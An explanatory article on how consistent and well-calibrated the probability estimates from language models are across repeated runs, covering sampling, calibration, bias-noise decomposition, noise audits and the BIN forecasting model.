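# Consistency and calibration of probability estimates elicited repeatedly from language models

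## What it means to ask a language model for a probability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, and it can then answer questions, including questions about how likely something is. The answer is often a single number, and asking again often produces a different one. Researchers study how much these numbers vary, whether they are logically consistent with one another, and whether they match what later happens.

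Suppose someone asks one model the same question five times, each time in a fresh conversation: "Will the central bank cut its interest rate at its next meeting? Give a probability between 0 and 1." The model answers 0.62, 0.70, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.65 (invented figures). The average is 0.64, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is about 0.04. Each request is a run, meaning an independent call to the model with no memory of earlier calls.

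Nothing about the central bank changed between the five runs. The differences come from the way a model produces text.

### Sampling and temperature

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give as the standard definition of a language model:

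p(reply) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and so on, and each factor also depends on the prompt.

The pick is usually a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The effect of temperature is easiest to see in log-odds, which for a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). For 0.8 that is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, and for 0.5 it is 0. The scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. This seems right, since the second step halves the chance that the event doesn't happen.

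When there are only two candidate tokens, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. A token with probability 0.8 at temperature 1 has probability 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but replies still sometimes differ between runs.

So one prompt defines a distribution of possible replies, and the five numbers about the central bank are five draws from it. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a model is a conditional distribution over outputs, and that treating it as a function with one output per input hides most of what it does.

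Many current models also write out reasoning or search the web before they give a number, and every early draw affects what follows. The stock forecasts in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which presents a forecasting system that can run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, suggest how this happens. GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same type of formula to get a starting probability, but it took the volatility figures from different sources. On one day in April 2026, news about a ceasefire with Iran drove the market, but the model counted it as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for that day. Those forecasts concerned different stocks, so they are not strict repeats, but two runs of one question can diverge in the same way.

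### Three ways to read out a probability

The number that a model writes in its reply is its stated probability. Researchers who can see a model's output distribution can use the token probability instead. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) has a model judge whether a given animal fits a series of earlier questions and answers, and the prompt demands exactly "Yes" or "No". The paper takes the probabilities of those two tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. If "Yes" had 0.54 and "No" had 0.36, the rescaled probability of "Yes" would be 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. For reasoning models, the paper uses stated probabilities instead. A third method, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to ask the model the yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. Seven "yes" answers in ten runs give a probability of 0.7.

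The token probability and the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs are mathematically related. If the reply is only "yes" or "no" and the temperature is 1, the share approaches the token probability of "yes" as the number of runs grows. At temperature 0.5, a token probability of 0.60 gives a share of about 0.69. The stated probability has no such relation to the other two. It is generated text like any other, and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly lists it as "a separate observable channel".

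Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 70% of the time to explain why a model's token probabilities can differ from the probabilities it states. A model that continues a story about a coin toss should produce "heads" as often as writers do, and writers may favor heads for reasons unrelated to this coin. A model that has to guess the next toss should answer "heads" every time, because that guess is right most often. Only a request for the probability itself calls for 0.7. A token probability of 1 for "heads" and a stated probability of 0.7 can therefore both be correct, as answers to different questions.

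Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how far a model's answer frequencies can be from the probabilities it states. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer "A" with probability 0.70 and "B" with probability 0.30. In 200 runs at temperature 1, it answered "A" every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. When they swapped the two target probabilities, its single answer changed from "A" to "B", so the model was responding to the instruction.

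A higher temperature does not help. On some targets, the log-odds between the two leading tokens exceeded 14, or over a million to one. Reducing 14 to 0.85, the log-odds of a 70/30 split, takes a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The problem gets worse after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between the requested distribution and the one the model produced, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the distance rose from 0.24 before that training to 0.44 after it. One would expect roughly this from the coin example, since such training rewards the best single answer.

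In that experiment the prompt supplied the right distribution. Forecasts are harder to evaluate because nobody knows the true probability of a future event, so researchers have to score them against outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

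*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares stated probabilities with the share of "yes" answers in ten runs, using questions from the prediction market Kalshi. GPT-5's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.165, where lower is better. Its "yes" shares scored 0.239, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The other four models also did worse with shares than with stated probabilities. The proposed explanation is that ten runs can only give probabilities in steps of 0.1.

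Chance variation across the ten draws is probably not the main reason for the 0.074 gap in score. If each run had answered "yes" with a probability equal to the stated number p, that variation would have added p(1−p)/10 to the expected score, which is never more than 0.025. It seems more likely that the runs mostly repeated the favored answer, as a sensible person would when guessing the tosses of a biased coin.

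Some odd token probabilities do reflect mistakes. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, statistics about the mental health of hospital workers. The statistics imply that a worker named Sam has about an 11% chance of having anxiety and about a 15% chance of having burnout. In a multiple-choice question, the model correctly picked 11% for anxiety. But when it had to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it gave "anxiety" a token probability of 99.08%, even though burnout was more likely.

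The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models' answers to factual questions and kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed. They changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. General claims about which is more reliable are therefore hard to trust. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), for instance, cites a review by Steyvers and Peters according to which stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities, but that ranking may depend on what text the experimenters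 put before the answer.

### Repeat consistency, coherence and calibration

Probability estimates can be good in different ways, whichever readout one chooses. Repeat consistency is how closely the answers to the same question agree across runs. Measuring it requires only one question, asked repeatedly.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, call the probabilities given for several questions coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues give the example of an incoherent forecaster who assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Real cases are often subtler. In one draw that Andrews and Sarkar report, a model gave 0.4000 to a stock return in a band just below zero, 0.3833 to a return in the band just above, and 0.8167 to a return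 in either band. The last number should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833, and this error can be detected without knowing the actual return.

Measuring calibration requires waiting for outcomes. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. A single outcome can't show this, because the event either happens or doesn't, whether the forecast was 0.6 or 0.7. Researchers therefore sort many forecasts into bins, often ten, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

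A model can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, suppose a model is asked for each runner's probability of winning in a series of three-runner races, each with exactly one winner, and it always answers 0.5. Its repeat consistency is perfect, but its probabilities for each race sum to 1.5, and only a third of the events it puts at 50% happen.

Suppose a model gives all three runners' probabilities of winning in one reply, and the runners are evenly matched. The first time, it returns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the next time 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each reply is coherent because its probabilities sum to 1, but the two replies contradict each other, and the runner given 0.8 wins only a third of the time.

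A model can be calibrated without having the other two properties. Suppose a model looks up one news report per run before a match between two teams. The team the report favors wins 70% of the time, and the model gives that team 0.7 and the other 0.3. The model is calibrated, because events it gives 0.7 happen 70% of the time and events it gives 0.3 happen 30% of the time. But in a second run, the model may find a report that favors the other team and swap the two probabilities. If two separate runs each ask about a different team, the model may even give both teams 0.7.

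Calibration is also different from accuracy. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, two events have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Alice forecasts 1 and 0, while Bob forecasts 0.5 for both. Bob is perfectly calibrated, because on average half of the events happen, and Alice has a calibration error of 0.1. But Bob's forecasts don't distinguish the likely event from the unlikely one, and his expected Brier score is 0.25, worse than Alice's 0.10.

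### Who relies on these numbers

Forecasting systems make the most direct use of elicited probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that produces ten forecasts per question and combines them. Its developers found that with only one forecast per question, the system's overall score varied a good deal from run to run, even averaged over 1,610 questions. A comparison of two systems based on one run each may therefore partly reflect luck.

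Private users seldom take such precautions. Andrews and Sarkar note that people consult models about the chances of major life events, natural disasters and economic outcomes. Someone who insures against any risk with a probability of 0.65 or higher would buy insurance on three of the five answers in the opening example. In practice, that person sees only one answer, with no sign that the model could have given others.

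Some survey researchers who use models to imitate human respondents routinely ask each question more than once. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collects three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and averages them. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses, and the rest was between repeated calls. This is some evidence that repeated calls give similar forecasts, but the percentage also depends on how much the survey responses differ from each other.

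In other survey research, the model's answers vary too little. Researchers often give the model a description of a person, ask for that person's opinion, and treat each reply as one respondent. Jang and colleagues repeated such calls 50 times and found that 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Asking once for the whole population's distribution of answers came much closer to real survey results, at a distance of 0.22 instead of 0.46. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that asking for the distribution also works better for most general-purpose models, but tends to work worse for models specially trained on human behavior.

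Asking a model the same question several times takes little effort and shows how much its answers vary, but not whether their average is accurate. If all five runs about the central bank rely on the same outdated assumption, they will cluster around 0.64 and all be wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish noise, the part of the error that averaging removes, from bias, the part that remains.

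## Theory: how repeated answers separate bias from noise

Splitting error into bias and noise is simplest when researchers know the true probability. Suppose a model reads a long description of a jar, which implies that 30 of the 100 balls are red. In five runs, it gives the probability of drawing a red ball as 0.35, 0.45, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 (invented figures).

The average answer is 0.40, so the bias is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and its square is 0.010. The answers differ from their average by −0.05, 0.05, 0, 0.10 and −0.10. The squares of these five deviations average 0.005, which is the squared noise. The noise is the square root of that, about 0.07.

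The total error comes from comparing each answer with the true value directly. The five errors are 0.05, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 and 0, and their squares average 0.015. This equals the sum of the two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

0.015 = 0.010 + 0.005

The equation holds for any set of answers. Write p for the true probability, xᵢ for the answer in run i, and x̄ for the average answer. Each error then has two parts:

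xᵢ − p = (x̄ − p) + (xᵢ − x̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared bias, the squared deviation of that answer, and twice the product of the bias and the deviation. The product averages to zero over all runs because deviations from an average always sum to zero.

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, point out that noise counts as much as bias in this equation but has received less attention. Removing noise therefore reduces the total error even when the bias stays. If the model answered 0.40 every time, it would lose the one run in five that now gives the correct 0.30, but its mean squared error would still fall from 0.015 to 0.010. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls the share of total error due to noise "error-incoherence", which is one third in this example.

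### Correcting for a small number of runs

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the model's long-run average, and the squared bias computed from them is too large on average. If a single answer has variance σ², the average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m, so the expected squared distance between that average and the true probability is bias² + σ²/m.

For example, if a model has no bias and noise of 0.10, five runs per question will make its squared bias appear to be 0.01/5 = 0.002, as if its answers were off by about 0.045. Adding more questions doesn't remove this error, because squares are never negative and so can't cancel out.

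We can correct the squared bias by estimating σ² from the runs and subtracting the excess. The usual estimate, s², is the sum of the squared deviations divided by m − 1. Dividing by m would underestimate σ², because answers lie closer to their own average than to the long-run average. For the jar, s² = 0.025/4 = 0.00625, so the estimated excess, s²/m, is 0.00125 and the corrected squared bias is 0.010 − 0.00125 = 0.00875. With s² as the squared noise, the total is still 0.015, because the correction moves 0.00125 from bias to noise.

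Multiplying the errors of two different runs, then averaging over all pairs of runs, gives the same result. The noise in different runs is independent, so it cancels on average, leaving only the squared bias. In the jar example, the products for the ten possible pairs average exactly 0.00875.

The corrected figure can be negative on a single question. Researchers who average over many questions should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average too large again.

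Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the same subtraction on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems to estimate how much a model's true success rate varies between problems. The observed variance is partly due to luck, so they subtracted the run variance divided by the number of runs. They conclude that two or three runs per problem are enough to estimate the variation both between problems and between runs. One run is not enough, because variation between runs can't be measured from a single answer.

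### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The names for the different kinds of noise come from research on people. In *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem. In one study of criminal courts, cited in the Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

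Some judges are harsher than others on average, which is level noise. Judges also react differently to particular cases. One may be harsh in general but lenient toward white-collar criminals, for instance, and this is pattern noise. Finally, one person may judge the same case differently at different times. strategy+business, in *How noisy is your company*, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. This is occasion noise. The book treats it as a part of pattern noise, and the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* calls the other part "stable pattern noise". Wahid and colleagues give the book's equation for the total, which the book calls system noise:

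system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The book recommends measuring these quantities with a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases independently. In one audit at an insurance company, underwriters set premiums for the same five invented customers. The premiums differed by a median of 55%, about five times what most executives had expected. Measuring this difference did not require knowing the correct premiums, but without them the audit could not show whether the premiums were too high or too low on average.

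In an audit of language models, each model takes the place of a judge, each question is a case, and each run is an occasion. Suppose two models answer two questions so many times that the noise between runs averages out (again with invented figures):

| | Rate cut | Recession | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Question's average | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

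Model A's average is 0.05 below the overall average of 0.55 and model B's is 0.05 above it, so the squared level noise is 0.0025. If the models differed only in level, A would answer 0.35 and 0.65, and B would answer 0.45 and 0.75. Each actual answer is 0.05 away from these values, so the squared stable pattern noise is also 0.0025. If each model's runs also vary with a variance of 0.005, as in the jar example, then the squared noise of a single answer from a randomly chosen model is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.005 = 0.010.

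A rate cut and a recession may well have different probabilities, so the difference between the two questions' averages is not noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) at first counted this kind of difference as noise. It asked people whether sentences were plausible, and defined pattern noise as the standard deviation of the sentences' average labels. As the paper points out, this gives 0.49 even if everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. Its modified formula takes the standard deviation of each sentence's labels, then the standard deviation of those values across sentences. This gives zero when people agree perfectly, but also when they disagree equally about every sentence. Neither formula gives pattern noise as the book defines it, so the paper's figures for pattern noise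 should not be compared with those from other audits.

Occasion noise is easier to measure in language models than in people because a model's runs are independent. A person who sees the same case twice may remember the first answer. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that humans cannot completely forget their previous thoughts.

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated a population of people who make decisions with advice from humans or algorithms. Variability in the population came from occasion noise in the environment, not from noise in the human advice, so they doubt that a noise audit can simply trace a population's noise back to individual sources. This objection seems weaker for separate calls to language models, which do not influence each other as people in an organization do.

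### Estimating each part

A full study also varies the wording of the questions. For example, 4 models could answer 50 questions in 3 wordings, with 5 runs each, which makes 3,000 calls. Statisticians call such a design crossed, because every model answers every question in every wording. They describe each answer as a sum:

answer = overall average + question + model + wording + combinations of these + run

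The method comes from generalizability theory, which splits the variation in a set of measurements by source.

| Source of variation | Name in *Noise* | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Question | None, since it is not noise | The questions' averages over all models, wordings and runs |
| Model | Level noise | The models' averages over all questions |
| Model and question combined | Stable pattern noise | Each model's average on each question, after subtracting the general effects of that model and that question |
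| Wording | None | Averages under different wordings, for the same models and questions |
| Run | Occasion noise | Answers from the same model to the same question in the same wording |

Researchers first estimate run variance by averaging s² over all sets of five identical calls. The other estimates then need a correction like the one for the squared bias. In the example, a model's average on one question rests on 15 answers. The variance of that average still includes a fifteenth of the run variance, plus a third of any variance that arises because a wording affects that model on that question in particular. Researchers must subtract both to estimate the stable pattern noise.

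This study's estimate of level noise is imprecise despite the large number of calls, because it depends on only four models. If model averages follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their variance runs from about a third of the estimate to about fourteen times the estimate.

Many studies leave out repeated runs, so they can't separate stable pattern noise from run noise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities. Differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 13% in integrity scores. The rest came from the models, partly from their general tendency to give high or low scores and partly from a remainder that combines stable pattern noise with run noise. Hardy and Kim (2026) had the same difficulty with ratings of school lessons in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They crossed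 transcripts, rating tasks, models and prompts, but had only one score for each combination, so their last variance component mixes run noise with the joint effect of all four.

The effect of wording is especially easy to overestimate. Suppose three wordings make no difference and run noise is 0.07. A researcher who runs each wording once will typically get answers that differ by about 0.07 and may attribute the difference to the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes most studies of prompts for this mistake and uses repeated runs to avoid it. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects models' performance, doesn't separate the effect of wording from run noise, but it presents its figure for that effect as only an upper bound.

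### Which answers are interchangeable

Whether a difference counts as bias or noise depends on which answers a person could equally well have received. Suppose the true probability of the rate cut in the table above is 0.40. Someone who always uses Model A gets 0.30 on average, a bias of −0.10. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between A and B gets 0.40 on average and has no bias, but each answer is 0.10 too high or too low, which is noise. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases.

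The effect of a prompt's wording can also be either bias or noise. If a company always uses one fixed prompt, the effect is part of its bias, and running the prompt more times will not reveal it. If each employee phrases the question in their own way, the effect is noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Under this rule, "How likely is a rate cut?" and "What is the probability of a rate cut?" could count as repetitions of one question, but "How likely is it that rates will not fall?" could not, because its correct answer is different. Comparing the answer to that question with the others would test coherence.

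The paper treats model and temperature as fixed choices. Averaging over runs and wordings reduces the variation from runs and wordings, but not the effect of the chosen model or temperature. To reduce that effect, researchers have to repeat the study with other models or temperatures.

Researchers also have to decide whether their questions are interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues' data contain five runs of each model on each of 99 problems. Pooling a model's 495 runs gives a confidence interval for its success rate that is about half as wide as it should be for new problems of the same kind, because five runs on one problem are not five different problems. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be if the aim is to estimate the success rate on these 99 problems only, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as chance.

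This also explains an apparent disagreement about how much repetition helps. According to Zhou and colleagues, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for a typical model and by 23% at most. Wang compares two models on the same questions and finds that noise between runs is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over runs helps a lot. If the same questions are hard for both models, the difficulty mostly cancels out in the difference between their scores, and noise between runs makes up more of the remaining noise. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, which probably reduced the noise between runs.

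### Where averaging stops helping

Averaging m independent answers divides the squared noise by m, but answers can share errors. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, derive the error for this case when they compare models with people as estimators of a group's opinions. With m for the number of answers, their formula is:

mean squared error of the average = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/m

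Here μ is the bias, or expected error, of an answer, and V is the variance of that answer's error. The correlation between the errors of any two answers is γ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always identical. The formula assumes that μ and V are the same for every answer and that γ is the same for every pair.

The last two terms are the variance of the average. The variances of the m errors sum to mV, and the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs sum to m(m − 1)γV. Dividing the total by m² gives γV + (1 − γ)V/m.

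Only the last term shrinks as m grows. Take μ = 0.10 and V = 0.005, close to the values for the jar:

| Number of answers | Error if γ = 0 | Error if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.0130 |
| 10 | 0.0105 | 0.01275 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |

If errors are independent, averaging five answers instead of one reduces the error by 0.004, but going from five to ten reduces it by only another 0.0005. After that, nearly all the remaining error is bias. If the errors have a correlation of γ = 0.5, the average of an unlimited number of answers has the same variance as the average of just two independent ones. In general, the limit is 1/γ independent answers, so with a correlation of 0.1, any number of answers is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

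Amin and colleagues suggest that γ may be close to zero for runs of a single model, since the random draws are nearly independent. This is right if μ is the model's bias on one question, but researchers often use a single μ for many questions, and then γ can be large. Suppose a model's estimates are too high on some questions and too low on others, so that its errors average to zero across questions. If the errors that persist across runs have a variance of 0.010 and random variation between runs adds 0.005, then V is 0.015. Two runs on the same question share the persistent error, so γ is 0.010/0.015, or about 0.67. Averaging cannot remove γV = 0.010, the same amount as in the example with a constant bias of 0.10.

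Averaging can bring only small gains when V is small, so small gains do not always mean that errors are highly correlated. When Amin and colleagues asked models what share of a group would find a comment toxic, averaging several runs of one model improved the estimates only modestly. They attribute this to how little the answers varied between runs.

Averaging different models can help more if the models make different mistakes. Amin and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may share errors, and Hardy and Kim found a strong case of this. Their 16 models' lesson ratings agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings, and combining the models worsened the match between ratings and students' learning gains. Hardy and Kim measured that match by rank order rather than squared error, so the formula does not apply directly, but the result shows that models can agree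 because they share mistakes.

### Why one outcome cannot reveal bias

The true probability was known in the jar example, but with a real event, researchers have only the outcome. Suppose the five answers from that example were forecasts of an event that had a 30% chance of happening. Their average Brier score would be 0.165 if the event didn't happen and 0.365 if it did. Neither score is close to 0.015, the answers' mean squared error from the true probability.

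The expected score is 0.7 × 0.165 + 0.3 × 0.365 = 0.225. It follows from adding one term to the error equation:

expected Brier score = bias² + noise² + p(1 − p)

The last term, 0.21 in this case, comes from the uncertainty of the event, and even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid it. But researchers do not know p. If the event happens, its probability may have been 0.30, or it may have been 0.40, in which case the forecasts had no bias. Researchers can, however, see the noise in the spread of the answers before the outcome is known.

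The outcomes of many events can reveal a model's average bias. If its forecasts for 100 independent events average 0.40 and 30 of the events happen, the forecasts appear to be 0.10 too high on average. The standard error is about 0.046, so even 100 events give only moderately strong evidence of a bias this large. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so an average bias of zero does not mean that every forecast is unbiased.

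### The bias-information-noise model

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event as "difficult, arguably impossible". Its BIN model therefore uses forecasts of many events. The model also includes a third component, information, because forecasts should vary when forecasters learn something relevant.

They explain the idea with a forecaster who must predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 0.25. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. This variation is useful because it correlates with the outcome. If a forecaster instead hears about an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss, the forecasts are again 0.5 or 0, but the variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.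 A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36 without further information, which is a bias.

For real events, the model replaces the coin with two hidden, normally distributed quantities. The first, Z\*, is the sum of everything relevant to the event, including facts that nobody can know yet. It has mean a and variance 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The mean a depends on how often such events happen. It is 0 for a base rate of 50% and about −0.81 for a base rate of 21%.

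The second quantity, Z, is the forecaster's interpretation of the evidence. Three parameters connect it with Z\*. (The paper writes them as μ, γ and δ, but two of these letters already have other meanings above, so B, I and N stand for them here.)

- Bias: B = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- Information: I = covariance of Z and Z\*
- Noise: N = variance of Z − I

B can be any number, N is zero or more, and I lies between 0 (no information) and 1 (complete information). The forecaster then turns Z into a probability:

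forecast = Φ(Z/√(1 − I))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so Φ(0) is 0.50. 1 − I is the uncertainty that would remain about Z\* if the forecaster had no bias or noise. With a base rate of 50% and I = 0.36, √(1 − I) is 0.8, so an interpretation of Z = 0.4 leads to a forecast of Φ(0.4/0.8) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If bias or noise adds another 0.4 to Z, the forecast rises to Φ(1) = 0.84. A single forecast does not show whether bias or noise caused the increase. Over many events, bias shifts the average of the interpretations, while noise spreads them out without making them more informative.

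The formula for the forecast assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise. If they knew, they would correct for both, and nobody could then recover the parameters from their forecasts. For example, the corrected forecasts of a forecaster with I = 0.2 and N = 0.2 would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with I = 0.1.

The model also assumes that the hidden quantities are normally distributed, that all forecasters in a group are interchangeable, and that events are independent with the same base rate. The parameters therefore describe a group's average behavior over a set of questions and cannot show how biased a forecaster was about a particular event. When Satopää and colleagues simulated data that broke the assumptions of normality and independence, the estimates remained reasonably accurate.

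They applied the model to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They rephrased the outcomes so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Without such a rule, B would have no clear meaning, because overestimating "yes" on a question is the same as underestimating "no". They compared groups of forecasters, such as people with and without training in probabilistic reasoning. The training warned against common biases, yet the estimated bias was 0.46 without it and 0.45 with it. Training, working in teams and selecting the best forecasters all improved forecasts mostly by lowering noise.

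*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) later found that simple averaging of forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

Researchers have begun to use the BIN model for language models too, as Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) do in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* with five runs per question. But noise in the BIN model differs from noise between runs. A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question has no noise between runs, but it can still have a lot of BIN noise if irrelevant details mislead it in different directions on different questions. Conversely, if two runs find different but equally relevant news reports, a noise audit would count the resulting difference between the forecasts as occasion noise, while the BIN model would count it as information to the extent that it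 helps to predict the outcome.

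## Theory: how random error can produce systematic mistakes, and a first test on language models

Splitting error into bias and noise doesn't explain what causes either one, and random error can itself cause bias. Answers can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so every error makes the answer too high when the true probability is 0 and too low when it is 1. Errors have equal room in both directions only at 0.5, so random error tends to pull average answers toward the middle of the scale.

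Two models of human judgment produce this pull, one through random mistakes and the other through a sensible adjustment for small samples. Researchers have since used both to interpret language models' answers.

### Misread memories

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) imagine someone who estimates how often it rains by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. Each time this person checks a memory, there is a small probability d of misreading it and counting a dry day as rainy or a rainy day as dry.

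Suppose the person remembers 100 days, 10 of them rainy, and d is 0.1. On average, the person recognizes 9 of the 10 rainy days but mistakes 9 of the 90 dry days for rainy ones. The average count is therefore 18, and the average estimate is 0.18 instead of 0.10. With 90 rainy days, the average estimate would be 0.82, and with 50 it would be 0.50.

In general, if p is the share of rainy days in memory:

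average answer = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

Costello and Watts call this model "probability theory plus noise". In both models in this section, p is the underlying probability in the person's mind, which may not match the real weather.

Individual answers scatter around 0.18 with a variance of d(1 − d)/100 = 0.0009, or a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging many answers removes this scatter, but the average still differs by 0.08 from 0.10, the share in memory. The 0.08 is bias relative to that share and the 0.03 is noise, although both come from the same random misreading.

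### Adjusting for a small sample

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives the same average without any misreading. In its model, a person recalls or imagines N cases but doesn't simply report the proportion in which the event occurred. (Here N is the number of samples, not the noise parameter of the BIN model.) For example, someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut stall, which hit, should not conclude that every throw will hit.

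The person therefore combines the sample with a prior, which is a general expectation about probabilities before seeing any cases. The model uses a Beta(β, β) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. With β = 1 it is flat, so all probabilities are equally likely in advance, and with a larger β it favors values near 0.5. If the event occurs in k of the N cases, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a Beta(β + k, β + N − k) distribution, and the person answers with its mean:

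answer = (k + β)/(N + 2β)

This amounts to adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses to the sample. With a flat prior (β = 1), one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1.

The count k varies from one sample to the next. It follows a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p), so the answer has these properties:

mean = (Np + β)/(N + 2β)

variance = Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)²

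Let d = β/(N + 2β). Then 1 − 2d = N/(N + 2β), and the mean becomes (1 − 2d)p + d, as in Costello and Watts's model. With eight samples and a flat prior, d = 1/10, so an underlying probability of 0.10 again gives an average answer of 0.18.

In the Bayesian Sampler, the pull toward the middle makes answers more accurate. If all probabilities are equally common, someone who reports the share of hits in eight samples has a mean squared error of 0.0208, all due to noise. The pull toward the middle cuts the error from noise to 0.0133 and adds 0.0033 from bias, for a total of 0.0167.

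But using the same prior for every event makes the person's answers incoherent. With no samples, the answers for "rain", "rain and wind" and "rain but no wind" would all be 0.5, although the last two should add up to the first. Zhu and colleagues point out that a prior that took the type of event into account would make the average answers coherent but would not reproduce the answers people give.

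### Why "A and B" can seem more likely than A

It can't rain and be windy more often than it rains. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge "A and B" more probable than A, and random variation can cause this. If the average answers for A and for "A and B" are close, the answer for "A and B" will sometimes be higher by chance.

If d is the same for both questions, the average estimates stay in the right order. They differ by (1 − 2d)[P(A) − P(A and B)], which is never negative if d is below 0.5. Costello and Watts conclude that the fallacy should occur at most half the time. In two experiments on Irish weather, they found it in 49% and 46% of cases. Some well-known experiments have found rates above 80%, which Costello and Watts attribute to how those experiments posed the question.

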